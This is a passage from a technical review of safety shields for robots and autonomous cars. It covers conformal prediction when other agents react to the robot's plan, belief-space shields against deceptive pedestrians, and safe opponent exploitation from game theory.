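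Prashar calls the formula a heuristic, and the guarantee depends on it. The formula ignores what the shielded car is doing, so a driver gets the same allowance whether that car is making room or cutting in, although the driver is likely to react differently. The detector also cannot distinguish a reaction from any other cause of a bad forecast. In the simulated tests, Prashar created unfamiliar behaviour by changing other vehicles' speeds by up to 20%. The shielded car did not cause those changes, so the tests examine the response to an external shift more than to a reaction.

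## Guarantees that survive a change of policy

Recalibrating until the radius settles leaves every earlier round without a guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee in each round. They assume a limit on how far a change in the robot's plan can shift people's paths, and enlarge the prediction region by that amount before the robot uses the new plan.

Suppose 90% of pedestrians stay within 0.7 m of their forecast positions under a car's current plan, and the designers know that a new plan will shift each pedestrian by at most 0.3 m. At least 90% will then stay within 1 m of the same forecasts under the new plan. The other 10% may end up anywhere, because the guarantee already allows a 10% failure probability.

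This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for inputs that an adversary has slightly altered. Here the alteration comes from the change of plan rather than from an adversary.

### From one round to the next

The method uses a fixed forecast of the pedestrian's path, with a tube of radius r around it. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a radius r₀ that is known to be safe, and compute the cheapest plan that keeps the robot clear of the tube.
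2. Carry out this plan n times and record the pedestrians' paths.
3. Calibrate on these recordings to find q, the radius that has the required coverage under the current plan.
4. Choose a new radius r′ that is at least q plus β_T times the size of the change in the plan.
5. Compute the plan for r′ and go back to step 2.

The size of the change is the largest difference between the old and new control actions at any time step. The sensitivity bound β_T is the furthest a one-unit change can shift any agent's path over a run of T steps.

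Step 4 is circular, because the plan depends on r′ and r′ depends on how much the plan changes. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that works, which means running the planner for every candidate. The other is a formula. It assumes that the plan changes by at most L_U for each metre of change in the radius. With κ = β_T × L_U, the condition becomes

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If q is at most r, the radius can shrink, so |r′ − r| equals r − r′. Moving the r′ terms to the left gives (1 + κ)r′ ≥ q + κr, and the smallest solution is

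r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with quadcopters, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues started with a radius of r = 8 m, set κ to 0.6 and measured q = 1.31 m. The next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. Shrinking the radius by 4.18 m could have made the others deviate by up to 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 m more, which the new radius covers, since 1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82.

If q had stayed at 1.31 m, the next radii would have been 2.25, 1.66, 1.44 and 1.36 m. In the simulation, the radius fell to about 1.02 m by the fifth round, so q must have fallen too. The other quadcopters were evidently easier to predict once the robot flew more directly.

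If q is larger than r, the radius has to grow, and the same steps give r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ). With r = 1 m, q = 1.2 m and κ = 0.6, the new radius is 1.5 m rather than 1.2 m, because the larger radius changes the plan and people may react to that change too. If κ is 1 or more, no radius works when q is larger than r, because each metre added to the radius could cause at least another metre of error.

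### How many runs a round takes

With α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of a bad calibration set (δ = 0.05), the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use requires at least 150 runs in every round. The value of q is the largest recorded error with exactly 150 runs, and the third largest with the 200 runs per round of the quadcopter study.

Cherenson and Panagou use the exact binomial distribution in their version for teams of robots, which reduces the minimum to 29 runs. With 200 runs, it would set q to the 188th smallest error instead of the 198th. For a stricter target of α = 0.1% at the same confidence, the simpler formula needs about 1.5 million runs per round, while the exact one needs 2,995.

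The 5% chance of a bad calibration set also applies to each round. Over 20 independent rounds, the chance of at least one bad set is up to 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take a δ of 0.25% per round, which raises the minimum number of runs under the simpler formula from 150 to 300.

The calibration runs also carry risk, because the robot makes them in the situation it is learning about. A 90% safety guarantee allows 100 unsafe runs in a round of 1,000.

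### Results with a car and a pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay at least 0.8 m from a pedestrian for five seconds. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and was also pushed away from the car, at up to 1 m/s when very close and at 0.2 m/s from a distance of 2 m. They deliberately left this reaction out of the forecast. Each round had 1,000 runs, with a coverage target of 90%.

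With the allowance for reactions, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m and the car's route became more efficient, while coverage and safety stayed at the target. The search and the formula gave the same final radius.

Three simpler methods lost almost all their coverage. One recalibrated in every round but did not account for the change of plan. Its coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. The drop probably occurred because the car at first kept so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted, which made the errors small. The resulting small radius then let the car come closer, and the pedestrian moved aside.

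The other two methods never updated their calibration. One kept q from the first round, and the other calibrated on pedestrians who did not react. Both ended up with radii of about 0.54 m and near-zero coverage. Their routes were more efficient than the robust method's, but only because the regions were too small.

Coverage fell so far partly because the simulated pedestrians were all alike. Random variation alone would move a pedestrian by only about 11 cm in each direction over five seconds (one standard deviation), so a radius that is 24 cm too small misses nearly everyone. Real pedestrians vary much more, so the same mistake would probably reduce coverage less.

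### Coverage without danger, and danger without misses

These pedestrians left the tube because they moved away from the car, so most of the prediction errors were in a safe direction. Near-zero coverage therefore does not mean that the car nearly always hit someone.

In the quadcopter study, a learned policy steered the robot towards its goal without accounting for five other quadcopters. A shield then chose the action closest to the policy's output that kept the robot far enough from each forecast path. Every method avoided all collisions, including the one that recalibrated without an allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had been trained together to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the robot's did.

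The absence of collisions is therefore better evidence of how the other quadcopters behave than of whether the prediction regions are correct. A robot with wrong regions can stay safe if other aircraft get out of its way, but the same regions might fail among aircraft that hold their course. Each round also had only 100 test runs, and 100 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3% at 95% confidence.

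The robust method's benefit in this study was efficiency. Its final radius was about 1 m, compared with 1.31 m for the methods that calibrated once, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

Measured coverage stayed above 90%, but the calibration does not guarantee 90% coverage for all five quadcopters together. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found a 90% radius for each quadcopter and used the largest, so all five might be inside their regions at once only 50% of the time.

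### The sensitivity of a pedestrian

The guarantee depends on β_T, and nobody knows its value for a real pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. One limits how much a person's next position can change for each metre the car moves. A formula then adds up these effects over all T steps.

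Even for the simulated pedestrian, whose equations are known, the formula gives an unusable answer. As long as the car stays at least 0.8 m away, moving it by a metre changes the pedestrian's velocity by at most about 0.76 m/s. Over 50 steps, the formula then gives a β_T of about 190 m per 1 m/s of change in the car's velocity, so a change of 1 cm/s would add 1.9 m to the radius. β_T is this large because the formula allows any shift in the pedestrian's position to grow by up to 7.6% at every step, which compounds to a factor of 39.

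Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula grows exponentially with the length of the run and can be far too conservative. The radius in their simulation had almost settled after three rounds, which would be impossible with a value like 190. As a practical alternative, they suggest trying a range of radii and using the steepest change observed. This estimate may be too low, so its failure probability has to be subtracted from the confidence in the guarantee.

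Estimating β_T this way is easy in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions under two different plans. On a street, the designers can observe each crossing under only one plan. They would also have to test small radii to learn how people react to them, before knowing that those radii were safe.

For some pedestrians, no finite β_T exists. Suppose someone crosses if the car slows below 5 m/s and waits otherwise. A difference of 1 cm/s in the car's speed can then determine whether they stand still or walk several metres.

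The car's plan can also jump. In the crossing example, the car brakes if the radius is above 2 m and drives on if it is smaller. The formula with κ does not apply to such a jump, but the search still does. If q is 0.7 m while the car brakes, the search can accept a radius below 2 m only if driving on would move nobody by more than 1.3 m. If the designers cannot rule out a larger reaction, the car must keep braking, so the method remains safe but never makes the car less cautious.

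### The other premises

The designers also need a safe starting radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any plan the robot might use. Such a radius is easy to find for their simulated pedestrian, who reacts at no more than 1 m/s and so cannot stray much more than 5 m from the forecast in five seconds. For real people, it is a worst-case assumption, and the robot needs a workable plan that respects it. If the only such plan is to stop for everyone, the first recordings will show people walking in front of a stationary car, and q may then be so large that the radius hardly shrinks.

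The proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3. Apart from sampling error, when the radius grows in a round, its distance from the fixed point can change by a factor of up to 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1. The quadcopter study used κ = 0.6, which gives factors of 3 and 0.75. Its radius settled even though the theorem did not apply.

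Convergence matters less here than in the fixed-point method of Binny and Dixit, because each round has its own guarantee even if the radius keeps changing. A radius that keeps changing does make the robot less efficient, and the designers have to keep recalibrating.

A more serious limitation is that the robot's plan is fixed before each run. The simulated car commits to five seconds of driving and does not respond if the pedestrian stops in front of it, so it loses the main advantage of the safety game, which is the ability to react to the other agent. A real car would brake, but the calibration would then no longer apply to the way it drives.

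In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) extend the same update to controllers that respond to the robot's current state. The unknown there is the error in the robot's model of its own motion, not the behaviour of other agents.

In one example, using a calibrated margin causes the failure it was meant to prevent. A system must keep its position x at or above zero. In its model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the control action, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The designers calibrate with a constant negative u, which in reality moves x safely upwards, and find a margin r that covers the model error in 90% of runs. With this margin, the controller requires u to be at least r when x reaches zero. According to the model, this should push x upwards, but it actually pushes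 x below zero at a rate of at least r. The model error is now at least 2r, so the margin no longer covers it.

### Teams of robots

A sensitivity bound is easier to find if the designers also wrote the other agents' controllers. In one simulation by Cherenson and Panagou, six drones carry a load together, and each class of drone has a safety margin for errors in its lifting force. Cherenson and Panagou used the control equations to derive a κ of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. They also simulated the same missions with different margins, and every change they measured was below these bounds. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins held in 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, compared with a target of 90%.

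Robots on the same mission influence each other, so each mission counts as only one calibration case for each class. The mission's score for a class can be the largest error among the robots in that class. To tolerate some failures, the designers can instead use a smaller error, such as the fourth smallest of five, which allows one robot to exceed its margin.

The system updates all the margins together because a change to the drones' margin can also affect the ground robots. In a formation simulation with ground robots and drones, when each robot updated its own margin without allowing for changes in the others', coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth round.

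In that simulation, κ was 9.4 for the ground robots and 10.3 for the drones. With values this high, a margin can move at most about a tenth of the way to q each round, and it can never grow, because any increase would require an allowance larger than the increase. If q rises above the current margin, the system must return to its safe starting margins. Cooperating robots can evidently be too sensitive for margins to adapt quickly, even when engineers designed all of them.

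### Bounds for each region of situations

β_T limits how far each person can move. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, instead limit how much the distribution of forecast errors can change. Their neural network takes the car's planned speeds as an input, so the forecast already includes an expected reaction. What remains uncertain is how accurate the forecast will be for plans that were rare in the calibration data.

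The method divides the inputs into regions and calibrates each region separately. A constant L_R limits how quickly the error distribution can change between inputs, measured by total variation distance. If d is the largest distance between two inputs in a region, coverage there can fall by at most L_R × d, so the method raises the quantile level by that amount. For example, if the target is 85% and the possible loss is 5 percentage points, it uses the radius that covers 90% of the region's calibration cases.

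Changing the plan may move the input into another region with a different radius, so the planner alternates between finding the best plan for the current radii and looking up the radii for that plan. If the new radii make the latest plan unsafe, it goes back to the previous plan. This happens within a single planning step, so the car can replan as it drives.

Wang and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crossing with one, five or nine pedestrians, who reacted to the car according to a model validated on real data. They used 200,000 calibration cases and compared the method with adaptive conformal prediction over 200 runs.

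| Pedestrians | Success, regions | Success, adaptive | Speed, regions | Speed, adaptive | Planning time, regions | Planning time, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 12.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 105 ms | 22 ms |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 8.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 110 ms | 36 ms |
| 9 | 100% | 93.5% | 7.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s | 117 ms | 40 ms |

The region-based method was safer and faster on the road. When Wang and colleagues added wind resistance to the car's motion, both methods succeeded in every run, and the region-based method was still faster. But planning took slightly longer than the simulation's control step of 100 ms, which they consider acceptable for a high-level planner.

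The theorem does not explain the high success rates. It guarantees 85% coverage at each time step, and over ten steps the failure probabilities could add up to more than 100%. The car did well because the regions were large enough in this setting and most misses are harmless.

It is also unclear how a designer would find L_R for real pedestrians. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it from existing data or deriving it from physical limits. In their tests, the collision rate fell from about 3.5% with L_R = 0 to 0.3% with a larger value. A larger L_R always makes the regions larger, so the drop shows that more caution prevents collisions but not that L_R measured the shift correctly. They acknowledge that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing, and suggest a larger constant there.

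The regions also have to be small, because the guarantee requires L_R × d to be below the allowed failure rate. For a ten-step plan, the input contains at least 12 numbers, nine of them planned speeds. Cutting the range of each number in half gives 4,096 regions with an average of only 49 calibration cases each, and every region still covers half of each number's range.

### Reusing recordings from the old policy

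*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) reweights recordings made under the old policy to represent the new one, so it needs neither a sensitivity bound nor new runs. If the robot took some action 10% of the time under the old policy and will take it 30% of the time under the new one, a recording with that action counts three times as much. A recording's total weight is the product of the weights for its successive steps.

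The other agents' behaviour cancels out of these weights because the method assumes that they respond to the same situation in the same way as before, so their part of the probability is identical under both policies. The weights then depend only on the robot's own policies, which the designers know. This avoids the common difficulty of evaluating such ratios. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which describes another method that starts from a policy known to be safe, notes that this difficulty has held back the use of conformal prediction under distribution shift.

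The robot has to choose its actions at random for this to work, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. A planner that always brakes in a given situation provides no data on what happens if it drives on. Kuipers and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the policy, but this is hard to justify for a car near pedestrians.

Weights can also grow very quickly. Five steps with a weight of three each multiply to 243, so a few recordings can outweigh all the rest. The region for a new case depends on the weight of its future path, which is unknown. Kuipers and colleagues therefore search for the largest weight among the plausible paths by sampling from a learned simulator. If the search misses the largest weight, the region may be too small.

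The first test used three simulated agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. One agent changed its policy by adding extra probability to choosing "down". Reweighting kept coverage at the 95% target until the extra probability reached 0.2, and coverage then fell below it. Ordinary conformal prediction was already below the target at 0.1. With the larger changes, 5% to 7% of test cases had infinite prediction regions.

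In a car-racing simulation, ordinary conformal prediction covered 93.0% of cases after the largest change of policy, and the reweighted version covered 95.5%. This was a weak test of how other agents react to a new policy, because the two opponents followed fixed racing lines. The prediction regions also included the robot car's own position, so much of the shift probably came from its own driving.

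The assumption that other agents respond to a given situation as they did before fails if their habits change, as when pedestrians learn that a cautious fleet always stops. The old recordings then describe how pedestrians used to respond, and reweighting the recordings does not change that. β_T does not cover this change either, because it limits only how people react to the robot's plan during a single run.

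## Opponents who exploit what the shield learns

A person could exploit the predictions of a car's shield by standing still at the kerb until the shield relaxes, then running into the road. This differs from stepping out because the car has slowed down, which is only a reaction to the car. Few pedestrians want to be hit, but a rival in a race or a thief trying to stop a delivery robot could gain from misleading a shield.

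Such an opponent can exploit most of the methods for narrowing the assumed action set B. It can deliberately behave as expected until a confidence-based shield becomes slower to react or the regions of adaptive conformal inference shrink. Calibration data offer little protection, because an opponent who knows the region can choose an action outside it.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, illustrate the weakness with fictitious play, a learning method that counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the method can keep the same count, work out the learner's next move and beat it. To be safe, the learner has to consider how the opponent's actions will change its model of the opponent.

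### Putting the belief into the game

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the belief-space shield, which makes the robot's belief part of the state of the safety game. In the paper's main example, a car does not know whether the person crossing the road is a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s but only in one direction.

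The assumed action set combines the actions of every type whose probability is at least a threshold ε. With ε at 20%, a car that is 70% sure it faces a pedestrian rather than a Segway guards against the actions of both, but once it is 90% sure, it guards only against the pedestrian's. If the Segway's probability later rises back to 20%, its actions return to the set immediately.

If p is the belief, the game equation becomes

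V(x, p) = min{ g(x), max over a, min over b in B(x, p), of V(x′, p′) }

where x′ and p′ are the next physical state and the next belief. The opponent's action b now affects both. The opponent may accept a worse position in order to keep the car uncertain, and the solution allows for this. With a threshold of zero, B always contains every type's actions, and the shield is as cautious as the worst-case one. (The 2023 version has an extra term for reaching a target, so a car that waits forever does not win.)

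The car can also act to gain information. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. When the car steered left, the person moved up the road to intercept it, a direction in which a Segway could not go. This identified them as a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front, because a pedestrian could not come back down quickly.

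### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. At every step, the opponent's next action must belong to a type to which the car already assigns a probability of at least ε, which means the true action always lies in B(x, p).

Worst-case safety then follows by the same argument as for an ordinary shield, because the opponent's real action is always one that the solution guards against. The car's own update rule determines the next belief, so the calculation also covers every belief that can result. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's motives, so it holds even if the opponent knows exactly how the shield works. It requires an exact solution for V and a correct model of the motion and the belief update.

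The hypothesis is plausible when people reveal their intentions gradually. Hu and colleagues give the example of a car that starts out confident that people do not cross highways. By the time someone is well into the road, the car will have seen them leave the verge and changed its belief. The hypothesis is harder to defend when people can change their behaviour suddenly.

In the example, the car's update treats each type's speeds as normally distributed around the middle of its range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a Segway. If both distributions have the same spread, a speed of 2 m/s is equally likely under either type, so a Segway rider can hold that speed indefinitely without changing the car's belief. If the car initially considers both types equally likely, the shield keeps guarding against both, so this deception can slow the car but does not break the guarantee.

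A rider can exploit the shield more effectively by standing still first. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 m/s, the car starts with a 50% belief that the person is riding a Segway, and it makes ten observations a second. After three observations of the person standing still, that probability falls to 18%, and the shield stops guarding against speeds above 2 m/s. After two seconds, the probability is about 0.005%. If the rider then sets off at 8 m/s, the car needs six observations to bring the probability back above 20%, and by then the rider has travelled 4.8 m.

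The car is still unprepared for this sprint when the game includes the belief, because the inference hypothesis rules the sprint out. No speed within a pedestrian's range makes the Segway more probable, so once the Segway's probability has dropped below the threshold, the solution treats the person as a pedestrian permanently, apart from any allowance for measurement noise. The real belief would recover, but the solution contains no plan for that.

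### Tests with an exact solution

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified crossing with five state variables, few enough to solve the game accurately on a grid. They ran 1,000 trials with each shield. When the opponent obeyed the inference hypothesis, neither the belief-space shield nor the worst-case shield failed, and the belief-space shield finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the worst-case shield. A shield that prepared only for the most likely type took 4.5 seconds but failed in 11% of trials.

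They then let the opponent take actions from types with a probability as low as 5%, below the shield's 20% threshold. The worst-case shield still had no failures, while the belief-space shield failed in 3.3% of trials. A simpler shield, which also ignored unlikely types but did not anticipate changes in its belief, failed in 3.7%. With 1,000 trials each, these two rates are too close to tell apart, so anticipating belief changes brought no clear safety benefit once the hypothesis was false.

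### The 18-dimensional simulation

The full version of the crossing has 18 state variables. Seven describe the motion of the car and the person, two give the probabilities of the types, and nine give the probabilities of possible destinations. This is far too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to play both sides of the game. A trial failed if the car hit the person or left the road, and it timed out after ten seconds. Each entry in the table is based on 1,000 trials.

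| Opponent | Worst-case shield: failed | Worst-case shield: failed or timed out | Belief-space shield: failed | Belief-space shield: failed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to deceive, kept within B | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Trained to deceive, free to leave B | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Trained in a game without beliefs | 7.4% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Walking to a goal, with random errors | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

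The belief-space shield did better against three of the four opponents. But it failed more than four times as often as the worst-case shield when the deceptive opponent could leave B.

Hu's 2026 study reports a safe rate of 94.3% and a completion rate of 99.8% for the belief-space shield, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% for the shield without beliefs. The opponent had learned to keep the car's belief close to uniform, so the car could not identify the opponent's type in time. The safe rates match the first row of the table, where the simulator moved any action outside B back inside it. They therefore seem to come from tests in which the opponent could deceive the car but could not break the inference hypothesis.

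The completion rates appear to include every trial that did not time out, even those that ended in failure. Based on the 2023 figures, the car reached its goal safely and in time in 94.1% of trials with the belief-space shield and 15.4% with the worst-case shield.

### Why the worst-case shield failed

With the exact solution, the worst-case shield was safer than the belief-space shield, as expected, since it guards against everything the belief-space shield does and more. But in the larger simulation, it failed in 5.2% of trials even when the person was simply walking to a destination.

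One reason is that a neural network only approximates V, so the guarantee no longer applies. Another is that the trials started from random states. The worst-case safe set is smaller, so more of these states probably lay outside it, where even a perfect worst-case shield might have been unable to avoid harm. Training may also have been harder, because an opponent that can take any action wins so often that the car rarely succeeds.

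Extreme caution can itself cause failures when leaving the road counts as a failure. In another simulation by Hu and colleagues, at an intersection taken from recorded traffic, the worst-case policy overreacted to the other car and drove off the road, while the belief-space policy slowed down early and got through. This is evidence that the belief-space game produced a better learned policy, not that guarding against fewer actions is safer in principle.

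In the intersection test, the belief came from Motion Transformer, a neural network that forecasts 64 possible trajectories for the other car. The simulated opponent learned to shift these forecasts in its favour. Hu and colleagues found that small deviations from the expected driving could quickly and dramatically change the forecasts, so an opponent may not need an elaborate deception to mislead a modern predictor.

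### Trusted inference regions

Because the inference and the neural network are both imperfect, Hu's 2026 study measures how often the complete system fails. It samples 20,000 starting states from the learned safe set, simulates ten seconds from each and counts the failures. A binomial calculation then gives an upper limit on the true failure rate with 99.999% confidence.

With 438 failures, the certified safety level is 97.34%. The opponent took an action outside B in 475 runs, and 338 of these ended in failure. The system therefore failed in 71% of runs where the inference was wrong and 0.5% of runs where it was right.

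A designer could shrink the safe set by requiring V to be at least 0.7 instead of 0.1. This would raise the certified level to 98.7% but exclude many states where the inference works well. Hu instead trains a classifier to predict, from the starting state and belief, whether the inference will hold for the whole run. The starting states that pass both this check and the test on V form the trusted inference region.

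The classifier learned from a million simulated runs. In a separate test, it rejected 4.67% of starting states and misjudged 0.92%. In 20,000 new runs that started inside the trusted region, failures fell to 107 and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of those failures.

Failures in which the inference was correct also dropped, from 100 to six. The classifier was trained only to predict inference errors, but it apparently also rejects starting states that are difficult for other reasons. This makes the region safer, but it means that better inference does not account for all the improvement.

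If a run would start outside the trusted region, the system has to refuse it or use a more cautious shield. In assisted driving, it could hand control back to the driver. The system checks this only at the start, so it doesn't detect an opponent who begins to mislead the car later. Hu notes that the system can repeat the check during a run, but by then it may be too late to switch to the more cautious shield.

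### A certificate for one opponent

All 20,000 runs used the same opponent policy. Hu states that the guarantee applies to the distribution of runs which that policy produces, not to every possible opponent. The 99.999% confidence accounts for the chance that the sampled runs were unrepresentative of that distribution, but not for a change in the opponent's policy.

Hu argues that testing against a strong opponent is still useful, because a less aggressive one will typically cause no more failures. This is reasonable if the tested opponent is close to the worst possible. But the opponent is also an imperfectly trained neural network, and the 2023 results show that such a test can greatly underestimate the failure rate. The belief-space shield failed in ten of 1,000 trials against the opponent trained without beliefs, which rules out failure rates above about 1.7% at 95% confidence. The same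 shield failed in 36.4% of trials against the deceptive opponent that could leave B.

The strongest opponent for one shield may not be the strongest for another. The worst-case shield failed in 7.4% of trials against an opponent trained, like the shield itself, on the game without beliefs. It failed in 22.3% against the deceptive opponent kept within B, although that opponent had fewer actions to choose from. Testing the shield only against the first opponent would have underestimated its failure rate against the second by a factor of about three.

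An opponent may also choose when to attack. The certified 99.21% is an average over random starting states, and the failures may cluster in a few kinds of situation. Someone who has watched many of these cars could learn to recognize those situations and wait for one.

Retraining the shield for each new opponent only partly solves the problem. Shen and How (2022) point out in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* that an agent that adapts to one opponent can overfit to that opponent's behaviour and so become easier to exploit.

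### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Researchers studying poker and similar games have found a way to exploit an opponent's mistakes while keeping a guarantee that holds against every opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A player who departs from it to exploit a weakness may earn more, but can be exploited in turn.

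Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a player can sometimes do this without ever expecting to end up below the value of the game overall. The player keeps an account of the gifts received so far, meaning the expected winnings that the opponent has given up through mistakes, and risks no more than the balance. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, give the update rule as

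k_new = k + u − v

where k is the balance, v is the value of the game and u is the expected payoff of the player's strategy against what the opponent did.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for one euro a round, with a fourth option that loses to the other three. The equilibrium strategy is to mix rock, paper and scissors evenly, and the value of the game is zero. If the opponent picks the fourth option, a player using this mix is certain to win a euro, and the player's balance rises to 1. The player may then play rock on a suspicion that the opponent favours scissors. If the opponent plays paper, the player loses the euro and returns to the even mix, no worse off than at the start.

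Winnings from luck do not count toward the balance. If the player mixes evenly and happens to beat rock with paper, the balance stays the same, because the even mix earns nothing on average against rock. Without the fourth option, the opponent could give no gifts, and the player could never safely leave the even mix. In games with hidden cards, the player counts only the loss that the opponent's observed actions prove, and assumes that the opponent otherwise played as well as possible.

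An opponent can make a mistake on purpose to lure the player away from equilibrium, but the account ensures that the opponent can expect to win back at most what it lost by making the mistake.

An earlier rule by McCracken and Bowling adds a small allowance to the balance each round, so the player can risk a little before receiving any gift. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the allowance is 1/t in round t, which adds up to about 7.5 euros over 1,000 rounds. The rule therefore guarantees only that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. When McCracken and Bowling added it to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, it significantly raised the total scores of 15 and significantly lowered none.

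Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead set a fixed budget for the expected loss per hand. Before their program uses a new strategy, it searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply and rejects the strategy if the expected loss against that reply exceeds the budget. This check does not use the program's model of the opponent, so a wrong model can reduce winnings but cannot push the expected loss over the budget. In a small form of poker, the program won 6.2 times as much from 24 flawed opponents as a method that waited for strong evidence before exploiting anyone. Another method, which used the same model but mixed equilibrium play with the best reply to the modeled opponent, could have lost 13.6 times the budget.

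Unlike Hu's, this certificate covers every opponent, because the game is small enough to search completely. But it limits only the expected loss, so the program can still lose much more than its budget in a single hand.

### Why a collision has no account

The account works because payoffs in a repeated game add up, so a euro won in one round cancels a euro lost in another. In a safety game, only the lowest margin counts, so a pedestrian who has let 100 cars pass is not compensated for being hit by the next one.

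The account also suits only two players who meet repeatedly. A car meets mostly strangers, and one person's patience cannot justify a risk to someone else. Even with the same person, the seconds a car saves cannot make up for an injury. An opponent who wants a collision can easily stand still for a minute, then cause far more harm than the benefit they gave the car by waiting.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* proposes a different standard for card games, adaptation safety, which requires that exploiting an opponent not make a player more exploitable. A relaxed shield cannot meet this standard when compared with the worst-case shield, because an opponent could force harm from any state that the relaxed shield adds to the safe set.

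The car can still safely rely on a pedestrian's distance, even if the pedestrian is trying to deceive it. In the crossing example, the cautious shield lets the car pass only if the pedestrian is more than 3 m from the lane. A pedestrian who steps back from 2 m to 3.5 m can no longer reach the lane in time. The worst-case shield already uses this distance, because the pedestrian's position is part of the state. By contrast, a pedestrian who stands still 2 m away for a minute can still reach the lane in one second.
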